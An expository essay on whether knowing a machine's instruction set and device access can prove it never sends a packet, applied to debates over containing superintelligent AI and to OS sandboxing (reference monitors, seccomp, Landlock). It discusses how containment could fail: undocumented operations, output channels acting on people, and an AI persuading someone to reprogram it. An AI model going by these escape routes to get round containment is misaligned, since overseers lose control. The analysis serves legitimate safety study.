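# Whether knowing a machine's basic operations and device access can rule out behaviours without predicting them all

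## What does it mean to rule out a behaviour without predicting it?

An exclusion argument starts from what a machine can do in a single step and which devices it can reach, and concludes that no program run on that machine can cause a particular effect. In the simplest case, a computer has no route to a network, so no program on it can send out a packet (the unit in which computers exchange data over a network), however long the program runs. We can be sure of this without knowing what the program is for or whether it will ever finish. People who design operating systems use such reasoning to confine programs, and it is also part of the dispute over whether anyone could contain an AI system more intelligent than its designers.

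Predicting a program means working out which results it will produce, in what order, and whether it will stop. This requires the program's text and often a good deal of mathematics specific to that text. An exclusion argument requires neither, but it also establishes less. Someone who has shown that a program cannot send a packet may know nothing else about it. Even on a machine simple enough to describe in a few lines, prediction can be much harder than exclusion.

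### A machine with four instructions

A program is a sequence of instructions, each of which names an operation to perform and the instruction to execute next. The choice of the next instruction may depend on how the operation turned out. This is the definition that the mathematician Minsky (1961) used in *Recursive Unsolvability of Post's Problem of "Tag"*, and the machine below is close to one from the same paper. It has a handful of counters, each holding a whole number with no upper limit, and a screen. Its instruction set, meaning the full list of its primitive operations with a description of what each one changes, has four entries:

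- INC c, j adds one to counter c and goes to instruction j.
- DEC c, j, k checks counter c. If c is zero, the machine goes to instruction k. Otherwise it subtracts one from c and goes to instruction j.
- SHOW c, j puts the value of counter c on the screen and goes to instruction j.
- HALT stops the machine.

Device access means the connections through which a program can affect or sense anything outside its own memory. Here, the program can access only the screen. The machine also has a working network card with its cable plugged in, but none of the four instructions accesses it. Suppose the card changes only when something writes to it and is idle when the program starts.

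At any moment the state of the whole apparatus consists of the number of the next instruction, the values of the counters, the contents of the screen and the state of the card. A trace is the sequence of states and device actions that one run of a program produces. Take a program of four lines: (1) DEC a, 2, 3; (2) INC b, 1; (3) SHOW b, 4; (4) HALT. It moves the value of counter a into counter b and displays it. Started with 2 in a and 0 in b, it produces this trace:

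| Step | Instruction executed | a | b | Screen | Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | 2 | 0 | blank | idle |
| 1 | DEC a | 1 | 0 | blank | idle |
| 2 | INC b | 1 | 1 | blank | idle |
| 3 | DEC a | 0 | 1 | blank | idle |
| 4 | INC b | 0 | 2 | blank | idle |
| 5 | DEC a (finds zero, goes to line 3) | 0 | 2 | blank | idle |
| 6 | SHOW b | 0 | 2 | 2 | idle |
| 7 | HALT | 0 | 2 | 2 | idle |

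Anyone can see that the last column never changes in this short run. It is more useful to prove that it never changes in any run of any program.

### The proof by induction

"No packet leaves through the card" is a safety property, meaning it requires that something never happens. Any run that violates it does so at a definite step, when the first packet goes out. "The program eventually shows a number" is not a safety property. No finite part of a run can violate it, because the number might still come later.

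The usual way to prove a safety property is to find an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every operation preserves. The statement is therefore true at every later step. The invariant here is that the card is in its starting state. Since the card cannot send a packet without changing state, the invariant implies the safety property.

If N(t) is the state of the card after t steps, the claim is that N(t) = N(0) for every t and every program.

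The claim is trivially true at t = 0. Suppose it holds after t steps. If the machine has halted, no further step occurs. Otherwise, it executes one instruction, which must be INC, DEC, SHOW or HALT. INC changes one counter and the number of the next instruction. DEC does too, unless the counter is zero, in which case it changes only the number of the next instruction. SHOW changes the screen and the number of the next instruction. HALT only stops the machine. None of the four changes the card, so N(t+1) = N(t) = N(0), and by induction the claim holds for every t.

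The proof does not depend on which program the machine runs. The instruction at step t+1 may depend on everything that happened before, in ways nobody can predict, so the proof covers every instruction that could come up. The work therefore grows with the number of instructions in the instruction set, not with the length of the program or the run. The same proof covers a run that goes on forever, because each of its steps has a finite number t.

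### Programs that are hard or impossible to predict

The argument holds even though the machine is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough memory. Two counters with INC and DEC are enough for that. Minsky proved this for a device with two blank tapes that it can move but not write on. The device can only step each tape one way or the other and detect when a tape reaches its end, so each tape works as a counter.

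Minsky's proof shows how to imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in which a head reads and writes symbols on a long tape. If the zeros and ones on the tape form the binary number k and the head is at square x, Minsky stores both numbers in a single counter as 2^k × 3^(2^x). With k = 2 and x = 1, the counter holds 4 × 9 = 36. To move the head to square 2, the program doubles the number of factors of 3. It replaces every factor of 3 with a 5, which gives 100, and then every 5 with a 9, which gives 324, or 4 × 81. Writing a one over a zero adds 2^x to k, so the program adds one factor of 2 for each factor of 3. The program makes all these changes by repeatedly multiplying and dividing by small numbers, which the machine does by stepping one counter down while it steps the other up.

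When the imitated machine would stop with the number N on its tape, the two-counter machine stops with N coded as 2^N, and Minsky saw no way to recover N itself using only two counters. Universality concerns which computations a machine can carry out under a suitable coding, so we can't infer from it what the machine can do with the answer, let alone whether it can reach a network card.

Universality does bring unpredictability. *Minsky the Theorist* (2016), an appreciation of his work in computing theory, notes that the two-counter machine has an undecidable halting problem, which means that no general procedure can tell which of its programs stop. Even very short programs can be hard to predict. BusyBeaverWiki's *Register machine*, a reference page on machines that have only INC and DEC, lists a ten-instruction program that starts with every counter at zero and stops only after more than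 10^(10^(10^10)) steps. Its analysts established this by deriving rules that skip long stretches of the run, which is too long to simulate step by step. For some programs of only eight instructions, nobody has shown whether they stop. One of them in effect generates the numbers 5, 7, 10, 15, 22, 36 and so on by a fixed rule and stops if it ever reaches a power of two.

Other programs have a mathematical theorem or conjecture built into them. BusyBeaverWiki mentions one of 85 instructions, by Rick Griffith, that would stop only if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. We know it runs forever because the theorem has been proved. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) describes a Turing machine with 25 states (a state is one of the machine's internal settings) that goes through the even numbers and stops at the first one that is not a sum of two primes. Predicting whether it stops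 would mean settling Goldbach's conjecture. But the four cases of the induction are enough to show that neither program can send a packet from the machine above.

The extreme case is a machine that runs forever if and only if Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is consistent. ZF is a list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive most of modern mathematics, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) explain in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* that such a machine can apply the axioms and rules of inference in every possible way and halt if it ever reaches a proof that 0 = 1. They work with ZFC, which is ZF plus the axiom of choice, but note that the extra axiom doesn't change what the theory can prove about whether machines halt.

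By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. A proof in ZF that the search for a contradiction in ZF never halts would prove that consistency. So if ZF is consistent, the search never halts, but ZF cannot prove this. To conclude that ZF also cannot prove that the search halts, we must assume slightly more, namely that ZF is sound and so proves nothing false about such machines.

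People have also built machines for this search. Yedidia and Aaronson's had 7,910 states and tested a statement about graphs instead of searching directly for a contradiction. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* records a long series of smaller machines since then. The smallest it lists, which Vladimir Reshetnikov reached on 21 October 2026, has 215 states and enumerates the proofs of ZF itself. Minsky's construction turns any such machine into a program for two counters, and adding a SHOW before the HALT would display the final count on the screen.

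When that program runs on the machine with the idle network card, it can never send a packet, for the same reason that the four-line program could not. This can be proved in ZF, the standard axioms of mathematics, because the induction uses only elementary arithmetic. But if ZF is consistent, its axioms are not enough to predict whether the program ever stops.

### The five premises

The induction is mathematically sound for the machine as described. Whether it holds for a physical computer depends on five premises. The induction itself relies on premises 1, 2 and 5. Premises 3 and 4 connect its conclusion, that one card stays idle, to what people wanted to know, which is whether the program can get a message onto a network.

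1. All operations are listed. The induction step splits into four cases and proves nothing if there is a fifth. An undocumented instruction would be a fifth case. So would a card that transmits of its own accord, say to announce itself to the network every hour, since that is a change of state that no listed operation accounts for.

2. Each operation does only what its description says. The case of INC goes through because INC changes a counter and the number of the next instruction, and leaves everything else alone. A real counter has a fixed number of digits. If the builder placed its storage right beside the card's memory, and adding one to a full counter spilled over into that memory, a program could write to the card by counting high enough.

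3. Every connection to the outside is listed, including other programs that act on the output. Suppose that a camera faces the screen and a second computer transmits each number that appears there. The card in the case stays idle and the theorem about it stays true, but the program now determines what goes out on a network. A correct list would include the second computer and its software, and would treat SHOW as an operation that reaches them. A person who reads the screen and acts on it occupies the same place in the argument.

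4. The behaviour can be stated as an effect on a listed device. Sending a packet is a change in the card, so the proof can look for an instruction that makes the change. Misleading the reader is not like this. SHOW can put any number on the screen, and whether the number misleads anyone depends on what the reader takes it to mean. Stating the behaviour as a device effect is also not enough to exclude it. "The screen shows 7" is a perfectly good effect on a listed device, but SHOW can produce it, and to rule it out one has to go back to studying the particular program.

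5. Neither the program nor anyone else changes the list. The step from t to t+1 uses the same four cases for every t. In this machine the program sits apart from the counters, so no instruction can rewrite an instruction. A technician who opens the case and wires in a new operation leaves the proof standing for the steps already taken and removes it for all the steps to come.

### Adding a SEND instruction

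Suppose the technician does add a fifth instruction, SEND c, j, which passes the value of counter c to the network card as a packet and goes to instruction j. The base of the induction still holds, because the card is idle at the start, and the cases of INC, DEC, SHOW and HALT are unchanged. But the proof fails for SEND. If the card is idle after t steps and the next instruction is SEND, the card is not idle after t+1 steps, so SEND does not preserve the property "the card is in its starting state".

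Some programs still cannot send packets. If a program's text contains no SEND, the old induction works for that program, using the instructions in its text instead of the full instruction set. This requires reading the program, but only to check for SEND. Programs that contain a SEND are harder, because we have to determine whether a run ever reaches it.

A four-case proof in ZF shows that the program searching for a contradiction in ZF never sends a packet. Suppose we put a SEND just before its HALT. The altered program sends a packet if and only if ZF is inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, the altered program never sends a packet either, but ZF cannot prove this.

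## Do the halting problem and Rice's theorem defeat the argument?

Turing's theorem on the halting problem and Rice's theorem both apply to universal machines, including the counter machine with the idle network card, but neither conflicts with the proof that this machine never sends a packet. People who doubt that anyone could guarantee how a program will behave usually cite these two theorems. They belong to computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions algorithms can answer. Alan Turing proved the first in 1936, and Henry Gordon Rice published a generalisation of it in 1953.

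### The two theorems

A yes-or-no question about programs is decidable if some algorithm finishes and gives the right answer for every program. The halting problem is the question of whether a given program, started on a given input, ever stops. Turing proved that it is undecidable.

Suppose an algorithm H could correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program stops on that input. Then someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to check whether P stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore stops if and only if H outputs that it runs forever. H is wrong about D, so no such algorithm exists. The theorem rules out a single algorithm that works for all programs, but not a proof about a particular program or a whole class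 of them.

Rice's theorem concerns the function that a program computes from inputs to outputs, which may be undefined for some inputs because the program may never stop on them. As Fox (2024) states it in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, the theorem is that a property of such functions is decidable if and only if it is trivial, meaning that every computable function has it or none does. Giving 7 for the input 0 is a non-trivial property, so no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether its function has it.

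The proof turns questions about halting into questions about the property. This version follows *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026). Suppose the function with no outputs lacks the property, and let Q be a program whose function has it. To find out whether a program T stops on an input I, we can write a new program that, on any input y, first runs T on I and then runs Q on y. If T stops on I, the new program computes the same function as Q and has the property. If T never stops, the new program never gives an output and lacks the property. An algorithm that decides whether a program has the property would therefore solve the halting problem. If the function with no outputs has the property, the same construction works with a Q that lacks it.

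The construction depends on Q. If every function has the property, or none does, there is no suitable Q and the proof cannot begin.

### When every program has the property

Sending a packet is not quite a property of the function a program computes, since two programs can produce the same results while only one uses the network. But we can count packets as part of the output, and for the machine with the SEND instruction we can derive undecidability directly from the halting problem. Given any program without a SEND, we can put a SEND before each HALT so that the program always passes through it before stopping. The new program sends a packet if and only if the old one stops. An algorithm that decided "never sends" for all programs on the five-instruction machine would therefore decide which counter programs stop.

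If SEND is removed from the instruction set, nobody can write the new program, because it uses that instruction. By induction over the four remaining instructions, every program on the machine has the property "never sends". The property is therefore trivial for this class of programs, and an algorithm can decide it by answering "yes" without reading the program. Rice's theorem doesn't help show that a property is trivial, so that takes a separate proof, which here is the induction.

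The four-instruction machine cannot send a packet even though it is universal. A program on it can simulate the five-instruction machine, using one counter to represent the state of the simulated network card. Whether the simulated card ever sends anything is undecidable in general, but the real card stays idle either way, because the simulated packet is a number in a counter.

### Harm, Control and HaltHarm

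Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied these theorems to superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. They model it as a machine with a program R that receives the state of the world as its input D and acts on the world according to its output. R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine. They call the machine containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that running R on D will harm humans, and allows it to act otherwise. Their argument uses three functions:

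- Harm(R, D) returns true if running R on D is harmful to humans, and false if not.
- Control(R, D) disables the run if Harm(R, D) is true, and allows it if Harm(R, D) is false.
- HaltHarm(T, I) runs the Turing machine T on input I and then executes HarmHumans(), a program that harms humans and takes a finite time.

Their Theorem 1 is that no algorithm computes Harm for every program and input. To prove it, they suppose such an algorithm exists and apply it to HaltHarm. HaltHarm reaches its second line if and only if T stops on I. Running T harms nobody, so HaltHarm is harmful if and only if T stops on I. The algorithm for Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This is the same construction as putting a SEND in front of a HALT.

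Theorem 1 is about arbitrary programs. Assumption 2 connects it to a superintelligence by assuming that R can simulate a universal machine, that D includes every input such a machine can run on, and that R's language contains at least one explicit operation HarmHumans(). The paper concludes from this, in Corollary 3, that the containment problem is incomputable, so no single algorithm solves every instance of it.

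Assumption 2 puts the forbidden operation into the instruction set. On a machine without that operation, the second line of HaltHarm cannot be written, and the proof of Theorem 1 fails. If the operation were also the only way to cause harm, Harm would return false for every program on that machine and would be easy to compute. An AI system might also do harm through people or other machines that act on its output, but a theorem about what algorithms can decide does not help determine whether it could.

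The proof of Theorem 1 also contains an exclusion argument. If T could harm someone while running, HaltHarm might be harmful even when T never stops, so its harmfulness would no longer show whether T halts. The authors rule this out because "a Turing machine is isolated from the external world", and they conclude that T is harmless because nothing it does reaches anyone. They draw this conclusion even though T is an arbitrary machine that may be universal, and no algorithm can predict in general whether it will stop.

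They assume isolation in two other places. They write that an algorithm for Harm must simulate R without affecting the outside world. They also begin by supposing that people have already contained the AI perfectly, and ask whether experts could then verify that it is safe to let out. Theorem 1 shows that no general test could settle this for every program, but it gives no reason to think that the containment would fail in the meantime.

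Other writers draw broader conclusions from such results. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list "uncontainability" among the proven results and conclude that impossibilities of deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, argue from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. The counter machine is also unpredictable in this sense, but deduction still guarantees that its network card stays idle.

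### Asking for soundness and completeness at once

A check on programs is sound if it never passes a bad program, and complete if it never rejects a good one. Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of "containable" requires both, since the control strategy must block the harmful runs and allow all the others. A check can easily meet one requirement alone, by rejecting every program or by passing every program. Their Theorem 1 shows that no algorithm that always finishes can meet both.

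Undecidability still allows useful checks that are sound but not complete. One such check refuses any program whose text contains HarmHumans(). It always finishes, in time proportional to the length of the text, and it passes no program that could execute the operation. But it also refuses HaltHarm(T, I) when T runs forever on I and the program never reaches HarmHumans(). Similarly, a check that refuses every program containing SEND would refuse a program that searches for a contradiction in ZF and executes SEND before halting if it finds one, even if ZF is consistent and SEND never runs.

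A finer check could follow every possible jump from the first instruction and refuse the program only if some path leads to a SEND. It would accept a program containing a SEND that no path reaches, but it would still refuse the program that searches for a contradiction, because a path leads to that program's SEND and the check can't determine whether the program ever takes it.

One can refine such checks forever. Any sound check that always finishes must refuse infinitely many harmless programs. If it refused only finitely many, someone could add those to a list of exceptions and get an algorithm that was both sound and complete.

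Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that in practice people must accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. A check of the program's text does make errors, perhaps a great many, but only by refusing harmless programs. If the only error that matters is letting a harmful program through, the error rate can be zero, though some useful programs will never run.

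The machine can also avoid refusing harmless programs by postponing the decision. Control has to decide before the program starts, but the machine could instead run the program and stop it just before it executes HarmHumans(). Every harmless run would then finish normally, and every harmful run would end just before the harm, without the machine having to compute Harm. This works because "never executes HarmHumans()" is a safety property. It also requires the machine to recognise the harmful operation when it comes up, which is easy under Assumption 2, where the operation is explicit.

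### The replies to Alfonseca and colleagues

Early versions of the paper go back to at least 2016. A commenter on the forum LessWrong answered the argument in a thread about the research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The comment was about sandboxing, which means running a program in an environment that restricts which operations and devices it can use. The commenter said that sandboxing an AI only requires being sure that it "can't send bits outside the system", except perhaps on some defined channel. In software, the AI would run inside a subroutine with one very specific output. The commenter also suggested a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, to guard against escapes through hardware weaknesses.

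This is an exclusion argument, so it does not need the kind of prediction the theorem rules out. The commenter was optimistic in calling the software part trivial. The exception for a defined channel also matters, because it leaves open what the AI could bring about through it.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published a longer answer, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, on 25 February 2021. CSER points out that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is quite predictable. Likewise, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people have still proved Pythagoras' theorem. CSER acknowledges that Alfonseca and colleagues try to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as subroutines, but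 replies that people could build an AI that does not do so.

CSER would restrict which programs the AI runs, whereas an exclusion argument like the one in the LessWrong comment leaves the choice of programs open and removes an operation. Under CSER's approach, someone would have to study the remaining programs. This can establish things that no exclusion argument could, such as that a program with a working network connection uses it only in certain ways.

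Someone who co-wrote CSER's reply objected, in a forum thread titled *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* from studying source code, that this kind of reasoning "proves too much", since it would mean that nobody could show any property of any program. Another participant pointed to programming languages such as Coq, whose type checker examines a program's text before the program runs. Every program that passes is certain to halt, but Coq does not solve the halting problem, because its checker also rejects some programs that would have halted.

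Alfonseca and colleagues already considered restricted classes of programs in their original paper. They accept that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that programs are correct, works for narrow applications such as train scheduling. They argue that it can't help with superintelligence, because such machines are written in general-purpose languages, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as their input. These features seem unavoidable to them if machines are to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

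This is a fair objection to CSER's proposal, but it has little force against the LessWrong comment. Sensors bring information in and a general-purpose language lets the machine compute with it, but neither sends anything out. If we gave the counter machine a READ instruction that copies a sensor's value into a counter, the induction would need a fifth case, and the card would stay idle in that case too. The difficulty for useful machines is output. A machine that helps with an epidemic has to tell somebody something, and Alfonseca and colleagues mention the worry that any communication with a superintelligence could be risky. But that worry is about the people who receive the output, and Theorem 1 does not support it.

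### Traits that Rice's theorem does not cover

Fox criticises the same paper from within computability theory. Fox calls any set of Turing machines a trait. A trait is semantic if, whenever it includes a machine, it also includes every other machine that computes the same function. Otherwise it is syntactic. Rice's theorem covers only traits that are non-trivial and semantic. Having exactly ten states is non-trivial but syntactic, and anyone can decide it by counting the states. "Contains no SEND" is also syntactic, and anyone can decide it by reading the program's text.

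A syntactic trait can also be undecidable. One example is having an even number of states and halting on every input. An unused state can be added to any machine with an odd number of states, so an algorithm for this trait could be used to decide which machines halt on every input, and no algorithm can do that. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a syntactic trait is decidable.

Fox argues that containment depends on how a machine computes, so we can't infer from Rice's theorem that it is undecidable. A contained machine must not reveal classified information, either in its output or while computing. Two machines could compute the same harmless function, but if one began by writing a secret on its tape and erasing it, anyone watching the tape could read the secret. A machine could also encode a secret in the left and right movements of its head. Fox agrees that containment would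 be undecidable if it concerned outputs alone.

Fox says much the same about intelligence. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, it would have computed the same function, but people would have thought it less intelligent. Fox conjectures that intelligence requires a limit on running time, which would make it a syntactic trait.

These points count against what Alfonseca and colleagues say about recognising a superintelligence, because that argument relies on Rice's theorem alone. The points don't affect Theorem 1, whose proof reduces the halting problem directly to Harm and works whether harmfulness is semantic or syntactic. Fox still expects containment to be undecidable because a machine might persuade someone to reprogram it. That possibility is a good reason to worry about containment, but it is irrelevant to whether an algorithm could decide which machines are contained.

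### Building a system from operations already proved safe

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, agree that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system meets a non-trivial standard for its outputs. They propose building systems that meet the standard by construction. The designer starts with a finite set of models and operations, and proves that the models have the desired property and that the operations preserve it. Any system the designer assembles from them in finitely many steps then has the property too. Like the network card proof, this is a proof by induction, but over the steps of assembling the system rather than the steps of a computation.

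Their example is a neural network made of layers. Each layer performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a network with finitely many layers always finishes. If the input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and one could in principle run the network on each of them and have a "judge function" approve or reject every output. This makes the question decidable, though checking every input would take far too long for inputs of realistic length. Running the judge on each output as it appears, and replacing any rejected output with a standard one that the judge accepts, takes much less computation. Like stopping a program just before HarmHumans(), this requires no prediction. They acknowledge that the hard part is defining the judge.

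Loops can break the guarantee. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until it produces a token that marks the end. Nothing ensures that it will, so developers stop it after a fixed number of tokens. But an AI agent puts the model inside a larger loop, where the model's output leads to an action and the result becomes new input. The agent may therefore run forever even if each call to the model finishes. The judge function also covers only one output at a time, and the standard for a single output may not carry over to the agent. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter for the whole system, or a parameter inside the model, that forces it into a final state after a limited number of steps.

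Not every property needs this remedy. A step that halts by itself may repeat forever in a loop, but if the steps in a loop leave the network card idle, repeating them any number of times does too. Approval of single outputs carries over to loops only in part. Every number a looping program shows may be acceptable by itself, yet ten in a row could make up a password.

### What finite memory changes

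The halting theorem assumes unlimited memory, but every real computer has a limited amount. A computer with M bits, including those that record which instruction comes next, has at most 2^M states. If it is deterministic, receives no outside input, and is still running after 2^M steps, it must have been in some state twice and will repeat the same cycle forever. An algorithm can therefore decide whether a program halts on such a computer by simulating 2^M steps. The same simulation would show whether the program ever executes a SEND.

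In practice this helps very little. With only 300 bits there can be about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues put the limit of what is tractable at about 2^80 steps, and compare this with 2^1,000,000 for one megabit of memory. They also write that establishing a property of one computer would need a much larger one. For halting, however, roughly twice the memory is enough, since the checker stores only a copy of the other machine's state and a count of the steps, but the check could still take far too long.

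The exclusion argument required neither unlimited memory nor a simulation. The induction has the same four cases for 64-bit counters as for unbounded ones, as long as an overflowing counter does not write into the card's memory.

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that considering only finite machines that halt doesn't remove the difficulty. Exhaustive search can decide whether a single fixed system is safe, but in the worst case the problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. For all finite systems at once, the question is undecidable, which follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. Gumbau Mezquita considers this second question the relevant one for an AI that modifies itself, because nobody knows in advance which system it will become.

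The paper derives a trilemma from this: no verification method can be sound, complete and tractable at once, where tractable means finishing in polynomial time. A sound and complete method answers every case correctly. If it were also tractable, it would solve PSPACE-hard problems in polynomial time, which is impossible under the standard assumption that P ≠ PSPACE.

The trilemma applies to methods that must handle every specification, and Gumbau Mezquita notes that the hard specifications are worst cases. "Never sends" on a machine without SEND is the easiest case, because a method that always answers "yes" is sound, complete and immediate. Once SEND is in the instruction set, a designer who wants a quick, sound check must give up completeness, for instance by rejecting every program that contains a SEND.

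Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a safe system will stay safe after it next modifies itself. The proof assumes that the modification turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. If no program on the machine can send a packet, rewriting programs cannot produce one that can, so the assumption is false. It could be true only if a program could change the instruction set or the devices.

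The paper counts boxing, which means cutting an AI off from networks and from anything it could use to act on the world, among the strategies that sacrifice generality. But it defines general intelligence by universality and open-ended self-modification, and a boxed machine can have both. Boxing instead takes away the machine's effects on the outside world, which can be a serious loss if people built it for those effects.

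### The four cases

Whether the theorems are an obstacle depends on whether the instruction set includes the forbidden operation and whether the language is universal. The hardest case to classify is a language that has SEND but is not universal. If memory is limited to M bits, "never sends" is decidable in up to 2^M steps for each input. If memory is unlimited but every program halts, we can find out whether a program sends on a particular input by running it, but we may be unable to find out whether any input makes it send. For example, a program could take a number n, run a fixed Turing machine T for n steps, and send a packet if T has halted by then. This program always halts, and it never sends on any input if and only if T runs forever. An algorithm that could decide, for every such program, whether it ever sends would therefore solve the halting problem.

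In the table, the instruction set stays fixed during the run. But when programs can pass permissions to each other, it can be undecidable whether a program will ever get permission to use SEND.

| SEND in the instruction set | Language universal | Is "never sends" decidable? | Is halting decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes, it is true of every program | No |
| No | No | Yes, it is true of every program | Depends on the language; in Coq, every accepted program halts |
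| Yes | Yes | No, and a sound check that always finishes must refuse infinitely many harmless programs | No |
| Yes | No | With finite memory, yes, but often at enormous cost; with unlimited memory, sometimes only for one input at a time | Depends on the language; with finite memory, yes, but often at enormous cost |

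## How do computers hold a program to a fixed list of operations?

The counter machine could not send a packet because none of its four instructions reached the network card. Ordinary processors have instructions that reach the network card, the disk and every other device, and the operating system needs them. If every program could use those instructions, every program could send packets. Engineers therefore build a smaller machine inside the larger one, where the untrusted program gets a short list of operations (premise 1) and none of them can change the list (premise 5). The restrictions can be in the processor, the operating system or the program's own code, and most systems combine them.

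### Privileged mode and system calls

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, describes a simple version. The processor has a descriptor register that holds two numbers, a base and a bound. The base is the lowest memory address the running program may use, and the bound is the number of locations it may use from there. Extra hardware between the processor and the memory compares every address with these numbers. With a base of 4000 and a bound of 1000, the program can use addresses 4000 to 4999, and the hardware blocks any other.

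This would be useless if the program could load its own numbers into the register. The processor therefore has a privileged state bit, and the instruction that loads the register works only when the bit is on. The same restriction can cover the instructions that operate devices. The bit is on while the supervisor, the trusted core of the operating system, is running. An ordinary program can turn the bit on only with an instruction that simultaneously transfers control to the supervisor at a location fixed in advance, so the program never executes an instruction of its own choosing with the bit on.

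We can prove this by induction, much as for the counter machine. Suppose the bit is off and the register holds the numbers that the supervisor chose. An ordinary instruction changes neither, and it can write only between the base and the bound. The supervisor's code and data lie outside that range, so an ordinary instruction can't change them either. The one instruction that turns the bit on also transfers control to the supervisor. The program can therefore affect the outside world only through the supervisor, so the argument depends on the supervisor's code being correct.

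Modern processors work the same way, but use page tables instead of a single base and bound. They divide memory into pages, often of 4,096 bytes. The page table lists the pages a program can use, where each one is in physical memory, and whether the program may read, write or execute it. The part of the operating system that runs in privileged mode is now usually called the kernel.

A system call is a request from a program to the operating system to do something the program cannot do itself, such as open a file. To send data over a network, a program goes through these steps:

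1. It puts the number of the system call into a register, along with details such as where the data lies in memory.
2. It executes the system-call instruction. The processor switches to privileged mode and jumps to the kernel's entry point, which is known as a trap.
3. The kernel reads the number, checks whether the program has permission, and either operates the network card or prepares an error code.
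4. The kernel switches privileged mode off and returns to the program.

Krzyzanowski (2020) points out in *Application Sandboxing* that a program has to use system calls for everything except computation. Its instruction set thus consists of ordinary instructions, which change only the program's own registers and memory, and system calls. To rule out behaviours involving a network card, one can concentrate on the system calls.

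Page tables restrict only the processor's memory accesses, but network cards and disk controllers usually copy data straight into memory, because passing every byte through the processor would be slow. If a program could choose the address a card writes to, incoming data could overwrite the page table itself, and the processor would then enforce the forged table. Many computers therefore have a unit called an IOMMU between the devices and memory, with a second set of tables where the kernel lists the pages each device may use.

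### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and to run their own programs on it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed that such a computer should have a reference monitor, which checks every reference by a program to data, devices or other programs against a list of what is authorised. The mechanism that does the checking must meet three requirements:

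- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

These requirements closely match the premises of an exclusion argument. A route around the monitor is an unlisted operation (premise 1), and tampering with the monitor changes the list (premise 5). The monitor needs to be small because people have to establish that it does nothing beyond its description (premise 2).

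Anderson applied the requirements to the Honeywell HIS 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. A bounds register kept each user's program inside its own memory. But programs needed the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the bounds check suspended, so the system did not always invoke the check. If the supervisor itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several teams had already broken into it. Anderson thought a similar criticism applied to every other system on the market.

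The teams that tried to break in were known as tiger teams, and all their known attempts had succeeded. Anderson was still unimpressed by this way of testing security, because a system could still have undiscovered flaws after the ones a team found were fixed, or even if the team found none.

Saltzer and Schroeder call the first requirement complete mediation, which means that the system must check every access to every protected object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They also advise being suspicious of any design that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since.

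Linux is far from meeting the third requirement. Its source code has tens of millions of lines, and although no single computer uses all of them, the part that runs in privileged mode is still much too large for anyone to analyse completely. Some much smaller kernels have machine-checked proofs, but most sandboxes in daily use depend on kernels like Linux's.

### Filtering system calls on Linux

Linux has several hundred system calls, and most programs need only some of them. A kernel feature called seccomp lets a user attach a filter to a program. The kernel runs this filter at each system call. Depending on the call's number and arguments, the kernel then allows the call, returns an error or kills the program. The filter also applies to every process the program starts, so the program cannot avoid the filter by launching a copy of itself.

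The filter must also check which type of processor the call is meant for, because call numbers differ between types. Call number 42 opens a network connection on 64-bit x86 processors, but on 32-bit ones it creates a pipe, a channel between two programs. A filter that assumed the wrong numbering could allow or block the wrong operations.

Seccomp's filter also cannot follow pointers, according to Krzyzanowski. When a program asks to open a file, it passes the memory address where the file's name is stored, and the filter cannot read the name at that address. The filter can therefore forbid opening files altogether, but it cannot allow only the files in one directory. Even if it could read the name, another thread of the same program could change the name after the check and before the kernel used it. Janus, an older sandbox in which a separate program approved each system call, was exposed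 to this kind of race.

Landlock, another Linux kernel feature, fills this gap with rules about paths. The kernel applies the rules after working out which file the program is about to use, so a thread cannot evade them by changing the name. A program can apply Landlock rules to itself without administrator rights, and it cannot remove them afterwards.

### A guarantee for commands nobody has read

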